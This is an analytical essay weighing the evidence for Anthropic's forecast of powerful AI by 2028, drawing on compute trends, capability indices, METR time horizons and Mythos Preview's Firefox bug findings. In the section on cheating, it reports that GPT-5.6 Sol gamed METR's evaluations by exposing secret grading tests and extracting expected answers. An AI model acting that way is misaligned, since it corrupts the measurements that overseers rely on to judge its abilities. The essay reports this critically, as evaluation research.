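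The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if the leading companies take a larger share, and they have room to do so. OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the top developers together probably used less than half. But a company whose compute grew fivefold each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold would double its share annually. At that rate, OpenAI would need 80% to 120% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028. It could keep its training compute growing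 a little longer by moving chips from serving customers to training, but revenue from customers pays for the chips.

The largest data centers take about two years to build, so companies must already have planned or started most of those that will train the models of 2028. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million.

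Power and money are harder to judge. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that the figure triples every year, which gives about 100 gigawatts in 2028. That would power roughly 100 million American homes, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, and cost at least $1 trillion a year at Amodei's price of $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt. The cost of training a frontier model is also rising 3.5 times a year. At that rate, if a frontier run cost $1 billion in mid-2026, one at the end of 2028 would cost about $23 billion. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and investors, who can change their minds quickly.

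Training text may also run short. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, 56 times the compute requires about 7.5 times the text, and people write new text far more slowly than that demand grows. Reinforcement learning eases the problem because a model's attempts at a task produce new data, but only for tasks where good attempts can be distinguished from bad ones.

Epoch AI judges overall that the main trends "appear set to continue through 2030". That seems right for growth in general, but less so for the full factor of 5. The table shows why the exact rate matters by applying the 2020 formula, purely as an illustration, to three growth rates starting in mid-2026: the recent trend, the trend without longer runs, and growth that only matches new chip sales.

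| Growth in training compute | Increase by end of 2028 | Fall in loss by then | When loss has fallen 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 56 times | 18% | End of 2028 |
| 3.6 times a year | 25 times | 15% | Summer 2029 |
| 2.5 times a year | 10 times | 11% | Late 2030 |

The losses at the end of 2028 are fairly close together, but the dates in the last column are almost two years apart. Because the curve is so flat, a modest shortfall in compute causes a long delay in reaching any given loss. So even a forecaster who knew the right level of loss could easily get the year wrong.

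### Amodei's extrapolation

Amodei argues mostly from AI's track record and doesn't derive his date from the formula. In the January 2026 essay, he describes scaling laws as the observation that AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as developers add compute and training tasks. He points out that three years earlier, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Progress has continued even though commentators have announced every few months that it was hitting a wall. He concedes that the trend may not continue, but it has held for a decade, and he thinks that if it does continue, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

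By June Amodei was more specific. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is the likely result if the scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which fits the forecast in Anthropic's paper.

This argument is stronger than one from the formula because it extrapolates abilities directly, without relying on the troublesome link between loss and ability. A short extrapolation from a long record is also reasonable, and such a record exists. Kaplan and colleagues cite work on similar power laws from as early as 2001. But "a year or two" is right only if the country of geniuses is a year or two of progress away. No one has measured that distance, and we can't infer it from the length of the record.

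Amodei also overstates the theory. In the June essay he writes that scaling laws predict an "exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" with more computing power. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law with diminishing returns, which is nearly the opposite, and Amodei himself reminded Patel in February of the "log returns to scale". Compute is growing exponentially, but with logarithmic returns this produces the same amount of progress each year, unless something else speeds it up. Some measures of ability, such as the length of tasks AI can finish, do rise exponentially, but no scaling law predicts this.

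Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take diminishing returns much further. In their model, extra compute eventually improves performance so little that companies with small budgets nearly catch up with the leaders. If they are right, diminishing returns would both slow the approach to powerful AI and shrink the lead that Anthropic wants America to secure. But their result assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of text, and developers have already moved beyond that.

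Another reply, in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, is that a small cut in loss may remove a large part of the avoidable error if most of the remaining loss is noise that nobody could predict. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the noise sets a floor of 1.7, reducing the loss to 1.9 is a fall of only 5%, but it removes a third of the avoidable error.

At least one model, xAI's Grok 4, fits poorly with the view that more compute is what counts. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. One model proves little, but Grok 4 shows that more compute does not guarantee a markedly better model.

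A more common objection is that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts this but argues that it gives no reason to expect the flattening now. For years, forecasters wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. If AI scaling began in 2019 and has run for seven years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is 7 / (7 + t), so the chance that it stops within two years is 22%. The chance that it stops between the publication of Anthropic's paper and the end of 2028 is about 27%. That is a sensible answer to people who are sure that progress will stop, but the formula gives only the chance that the trend ends, and the trend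 could continue to 2028 without reaching the country of geniuses.

Another objection concerns what the models are learning. It is probably the most serious one, though forecasters who echo Anthropic worry about it least. Patel, borrowing from the AI researcher Rich Sutton, suggested to Amodei that a system that could really learn as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars and specially built exercises to learn Excel. Amodei replied that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and coped badly with other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to everything else. He admits some doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR,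 or writing a novel. That doubt matters because his definition of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels, and fundamental discoveries are most of the reason for wanting it.

In the same interview, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, which is very confident, but over a much longer period than the paper's. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if it was so close. Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for a country of geniuses arriving in mid-2027 and it arrived in mid-2028 instead. So he treats a one-year error as a serious possibility when his company's money is at stake, and a one-year delay from mid-2028 would make the forecast wrong.

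## Measured trends: capability scores and the length of tasks AI can finish

A forecaster can quantify Amodei's argument from the track record by extrapolating measured abilities. Anthropic's paper includes no such trend line, but researchers publish two that could support its date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR's time horizon, which Amodei cites, is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the hours they take skilled humans.

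### How the index works

No single benchmark can track a long trend, because tests hard enough for 2026 models are far too hard for 2022 models. The ECI links old and new models through the ones in between. It uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who took different exams. Ho and colleagues applied this method to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. A simple version of the formula is:

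score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores, even if most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. But the same 10-point difference between models at 180 and 190 would raise the score only from 95% to 98%, and a few wrongly marked questions could hide that gap. The index therefore needs benchmarks whose difficulty is close to the best models' capability, and new models soon become too capable for them.

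### What a score of 204 would mean

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The end of 2028 is about 2.14 years after Fable 5.2's release, so if the trend continues, the best score by then will be:

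174 + 14 × 2.14 ≈ 204

A score of 204 would mean that the best model is about as far ahead of Fable 5.2 as Fable 5.2 is ahead of the best models from around the end of 2024. That is a large advance, but it could fall short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI or go well past it. We can't tell which from the score, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 1,000 to every score on the scale would change nothing, and no point on it corresponds to a Nobel Prize winner.

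Researchers could partly fix this by giving the benchmarks to leading specialists and scoring them on the same scale. But the score would still cover only the skills that the benchmarks test, which mostly concern intelligence, the first of Amodei's six properties. A model's ECI score doesn't measure how many copies of the model its owner can run or whether those copies can work together.

### Is the trend getting steeper?

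Anthropic predicts an acceleration in its paper, and had published some evidence for one a month earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

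Anthropic plotted the best score of each Claude model against time, leaving out models that didn't beat their predecessors. It then fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to the models after it. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three breakpoints Anthropic used.

The range is wide because there are so few models after the breakpoint. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the breakpoint is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a 3-point error in Mythos Preview's score would put the slope of a line between the two models off by 18 points a year, more than the entire earlier growth rate.

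The score could well be wrong by that much. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic called the error bars "quite large". It calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It was least certain about the choice of benchmarks, because another equally reasonable set could have given the model a higher or lower score. Anthropic credited the jump to human research rather than help from AI, and didn't know whether later models would stay on the steeper line.

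In the system card for Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a single line to the capability scores of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above that line, within the normal error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes this lead to Mythos Preview's extra size. If that is right, Anthropic gained a few months once by building a bigger model, and the underlying rate of progress did not change. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) released in late May, did not surpass Mythos Preview either.

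Later evidence makes a real acceleration more likely. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

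According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the results from public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate, but the results from unreleased internal models rule that out. Outsiders therefore can't check the best evidence for the acceleration. Infobae also reports that METR has two reservations. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any normal rate afterwards look fast.

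If the public index also started to rise 1.9 times as fast, at about 27 points a year, the best model would reach 204 around the end of 2027 instead of 2028. An acceleration of this size therefore makes Anthropic's date more plausible whatever score powerful AI requires, though it doesn't show what that score is.

### What a time horizon measures

Hours of human work are easier to interpret than points on an index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at them. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve can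 be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

METR first measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80% reliability, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that b is about 0.58, which gives a curve that falls very slowly as tasks get longer. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about 7 minutes, but would still have a 22% chance of finishing a task that takes a person a full work week.

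The horizon measures how long tasks take people. AI agents typically complete them several times faster. A model also doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

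### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), task length rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth has been faster since 2023, with METR's estimate given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* as one doubling every 129 days, or a little over four months (95% interval: 104 to 158 days). A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts based on it soon seemed much too conservative.

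The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that large is 1.2 doublings and would move a forecast by about five months at the faster rate or eight at the slower. METR may also have tested more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

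*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks and reports a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's. But its horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

But equal doublings might not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have little more trouble with a 30-minute task than with a 2-minute one. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The best models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid growth in those years may have required little improvement. But growth didn't slow afterwards. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 4.2 times in 14 months, or once every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence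 interval, each doubling took less than five months.

### When could AI do a month's work?

Amodei's definition includes tasks that last for weeks, so a working month of 160 hours is a reasonable target. He cites a horizon of about four hours for Opus 4.5. A month is 40 times as long, or 5.3 doublings away:

4 hours × 2^5.3 ≈ 160 hours

Counting from November 2025, this takes about 21 months at four months per doubling (until about August 2027) and 37 months at seven months per doubling (until about December 2028). The table repeats the calculation for two newer models. METR (2026) published three estimates for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depends on how the evaluators treat cheating.

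| Starting point | Time horizon | Doublings needed | Month's work, at 4 months per doubling | Month's work, at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours | 5.3 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.7 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 3.8 | October 2027 | September 2028 |
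| GPT-5.6 Sol, ignoring attempts with cheating | 71 hours | 1.2 | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | 0 | Already reached | Already reached |

Every date in the table falls before the end of 2028, even at the slower rate of growth. This is the strongest support any measured trend gives Anthropic's date, but the dates in the table are only for tasks that AI would fail half the time.

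Requiring 80% reliability makes the projected date much later. Opus 4.5's horizon at that level was 27 minutes, which would have to double 8.5 times to reach a working month. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so AI would reach a working month at 80% reliability in about September 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in late 2030 if it doubles every seven. An employer would probably want more than 80% reliability from a smart employee. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% reliability because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

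A less demanding target gives an earlier date. If the target is a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, Opus 4.5 was only 3.3 doublings short of it at 50% reliability, and AI would reach it in 2027 at either rate.

### Cheating and tests that are too easy

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests used to grade its work. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Cheating was especially common on the longest tasks, so excluding the attempts where it cheated left METR with no data for several of the tasks that mattered most. The interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or over five years of full-time work.

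Counting cheating as failure is the strictest choice, but it may understate what a model can do, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success clearly overstates the model's ability. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so the problem goes well beyond one model.

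METR has also run short of difficult tasks. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that it must build much longer ones. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its abilities end. People had done only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR acknowledges that the times for the others are estimates. All the dates in the table therefore depend on extending a trend into a range that METR mostly can't measure.

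### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and produce results that a computer can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR itself has pointed out: the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't complete a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to manage a messy one, although completing the tidy task doesn't show that it could do the messy one.

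How clearly a task is defined can matter more than how long it takes. METR reported in April 2026 that AI agents had completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. That is close to the target in the table, more than a year before most of its dates. But rebuilding an existing program doesn't require deciding what it should do, which is often the hard part.

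In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results matter more than another doubling on coding tasks would, because Amodei's definition covers most fields, many of which depend on judgment that no program can grade.

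Records of real work give a much lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks under the strictest scoring. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

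Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that forecasts based on METR's horizons and the ECI greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is right that there is a gap, at least for OpenAI's research, but the evidence that it is growing is more mixed. He points out that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But in March, the agents succeeded at only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

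A two-hour horizon would have to double about 6.3 times to reach a working month. Starting in October 2026, that would happen in about November 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven.

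## One model's performance: Mythos Preview and the Firefox bugs

In the 2028 paper, Anthropic's only concrete evidence that AI's abilities are rising is the number of security bugs that Firefox's makers fixed in April 2026 with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. This figure comes from real work instead of a benchmark.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and, unusually, didn't put it on general sale. It is a general-purpose model like the rest of the Claude family. But Anthropic judged that it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker, for example, steal data or take over a computer. Anthropic wanted defenders to have such a model before attackers did. Under the plan in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners would use the model to search for flaws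 in their own software and in open-source programs. Over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### Checking the Firefox figures

Anthropic writes that Firefox fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times its monthly average for that year. The two halves of the claim agree, because 20 average months make about 1.7 years. They also match the records of Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Willison (2026), in a short blog post, lists the monthly counts from Mozilla's chart. They add up to 258 fixes in 2025, or 21.5 a month, against 423 in April 2026:

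423 / 21.5 ≈ 19.7 times the monthly average

423 / 258 ≈ 1.6 years' worth

So the claim is accurate, but Mythos Preview did not find all 423 bugs. The table uses the breakdown in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Three of the numbers are approximate because Mozilla splits 111 of the bugs only "roughly" into thirds. Fuzzing is an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes.

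| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox version 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other versions | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the bugs, or nearly three quarters. The remaining 115 were still more than five times the 2025 average. The rise also began before April. Mozilla fixed 61 bugs in February and 76 in March, after Anthropic started sending it flaws that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found.

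Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148 and Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Between the two versions, Mozilla also built a much better system for using such models. The system gives a model one file of Firefox's code, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model then runs the test, which filters out most false alarms. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files, and the rest of the system removes duplicates and passes the bugs to engineers. Mozilla credits its results to both better models and better ways of using them. To separate the two, someone would have to run both models through the same finished system on the same code, and these figures don't come from such a test.

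People also did a lot of the work. Over 100 contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Anthropic's figure counts fixes, so it partly measures how many engineers Mozilla assigned and how long they worked each day.

Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, so April looks like the clearing of a backlog, which can produce one extraordinary month without an upward trend. The backlog wasn't empty afterwards, though. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that in November Mozilla was still using frontier models to find flaws. That month OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). By then at least two companies had models that could do this work.

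Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could break into Firefox with that bug alone, because the browser has several layers of defence and Mozilla generally doesn't build attacks to test whether a bug can be exploited. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, but had seen no bug that an elite human couldn't have found. If that is right, the model had reached about the top human level in one speciality by April 2026. Amodei's definition requires roughly that level in most fields.

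### How far ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence as of June and distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack. Benchmarks mostly measure the second skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into a security version of its capabilities index and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was three months ahead.

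A blog post from May, *How good is Mythos?*, puts the model less than a month ahead on security and level with GPT-5.5. Its estimate differs from Epoch AI's mainly because it relies on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's is for the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI also had newer, harder benchmarks, and on some of the older ones both models were already close to the maximum score. Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for the model that the 2028 paper describes.

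The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both versions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version succeeded at 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

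A modest improvement can look like a leap when it lets a model complete a long task for the first time. The company simulation has 32 steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and one failure ends the attempt, it will finish 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attempts. If its reliability per step rises to 98%, it will finish about 52%. Something like this may have happened here, since Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, according to *How good is Mythos?* Sudden successes could happen the same way in other fields, where models may now be failing at the last few steps of a long task.

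For a forecast, it matters whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster progress. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend substantially, but in May AISI considered it unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new trend. Mythos Preview also completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to show how large the break was. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better at security, but the two months between the releases are too short to show much.

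One model isn't enough to show whether this was a single jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress. A single jump would bring any forecast date forward by only about seven months, so security skills expected in mid-2029 on the old trend would arrive in late 2028. A lasting change in the rate, which is what Anthropic means by an "acceleration period", would bring dates forward by more the further away they are.

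### Better models or more searching?

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, which is the skill the Firefox figure reflects. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 organisations and found about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. These rises are large, but far smaller than the 20-fold rise in Anthropic's unusually striking example, Firefox, even allowing for the minor bugs in Mozilla's count.

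Epoch AI points out that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million. If a company pays for ten times as much searching, it will find more flaws even with last year's model. Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn that counts of published vulnerabilities are not a reliable guide to security, because companies don't have to record the ones they discover themselves. Mozilla recently began publishing a separate notice for each memory-safety bug it finds internally instead of grouping them, which will raise its count even if the software doesn't change.

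In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its partners had found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Experts, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures whose details it won't release. Anthropic has since published a ledger of its findings, but the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile the entries with the 421 fixes that Anthropic claimed.

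Curl, a data transfer program with over twenty billion installations, gained the least from its scan. Its developers had already made 200 to 300 fixes in under a year with the help of other AI tools. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone ran for them, in which Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though he thinks highly of AI tools for this work in general.

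Epoch AI suggests that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but many vulnerabilities remained. In June, curl's developers fixed 18, one of them 25 years old. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports that the AI security company AISLE had found six of these, more than any other security organisation. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced 22 more for the October release, including one of high severity. Mythos Preview's result came from a single scan, and a longer search might have found some of these vulnerabilities too. Still, the curl case fits Epoch AI's view that the model's practical advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and showing which flaws mattered than from finding flaws that others missed.

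Even in software, flaws were fixed more slowly than they were found. By 22 May, after several months of bug-hunting, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic also acknowledges that maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. The delay is a small example of the gap between capability and effects in Amodei's footnote.

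### From security to most fields

Security suits AI because success is easy to check. If a model produces an input that is supposed to crash Firefox, a computer can test it. The model can make thousands of wrong guesses with little harm, and Mozilla's staff never have to read most of them. Checking is rarely this easy in biology. If a model generated 10,000 drug targets, of which 271 were good, biologists might need years of experiments to identify the good ones. The Firefox bugs are therefore some evidence about the fields in Amodei's definition where a computer can check the answers, but very little about the others.

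The Firefox results also provide little evidence about the other properties he lists. Mozilla's copies of the model each worked on a separate file, so they never had to collaborate. People decided where to look and took responsibility for the fixes.

Anthropic reasonably replies that nobody taught the model this speciality, and that its security skills result from its general strength in coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also attributes them to general training instead of practice on security tasks. If the model had only practised finding bugs, its success would be no evidence of what AI could do in medicine. But if better general training can produce elite security skills as a by-product, it might produce expertise in other fields in the same way.

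But security is close to coding, since finding flaws consists largely of reading and running code. A general improvement should also show up in other areas, where the gains look smaller. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was one to two months ahead of the trend in general ability, and about 1.2 months ahead on a test of very hard academic questions. At finding obscure information on the web, it scored 86.9%, behind GPT-5.5 Pro's 90.1%. Anthropic's internal index puts the general lead at five to seven months, but its trend line includes only Anthropic's own models. The error ranges are wide enough that the security lead might not be exceptional, but the comparison with other companies' models suggests that it was.

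That makes the Firefox result weaker evidence for the 2028 forecast. Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers most fields, so its arrival depends on the slower fields as well as the fastest. A lead of seven months in security, or even two years, wouldn't bring the date forward if progress in biology and engineering stayed on its old course. The lead could still bring it forward indirectly, if the same coding skill helped Anthropic's researchers build better models for other fields.

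## Anthropic's own records and staff surveys

This kind of help is the feedback loop that the 2028 paper relies on. Anthropic writes that the "loop will tighten further" as frontier models do more AI research, and expects these models to help build their successors.

A model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the people developing the next model. These people find better training methods sooner, so the next model comes earlier or is more capable, and it then helps more. Researchers still have to test their ideas by training models, so each cycle needs compute.

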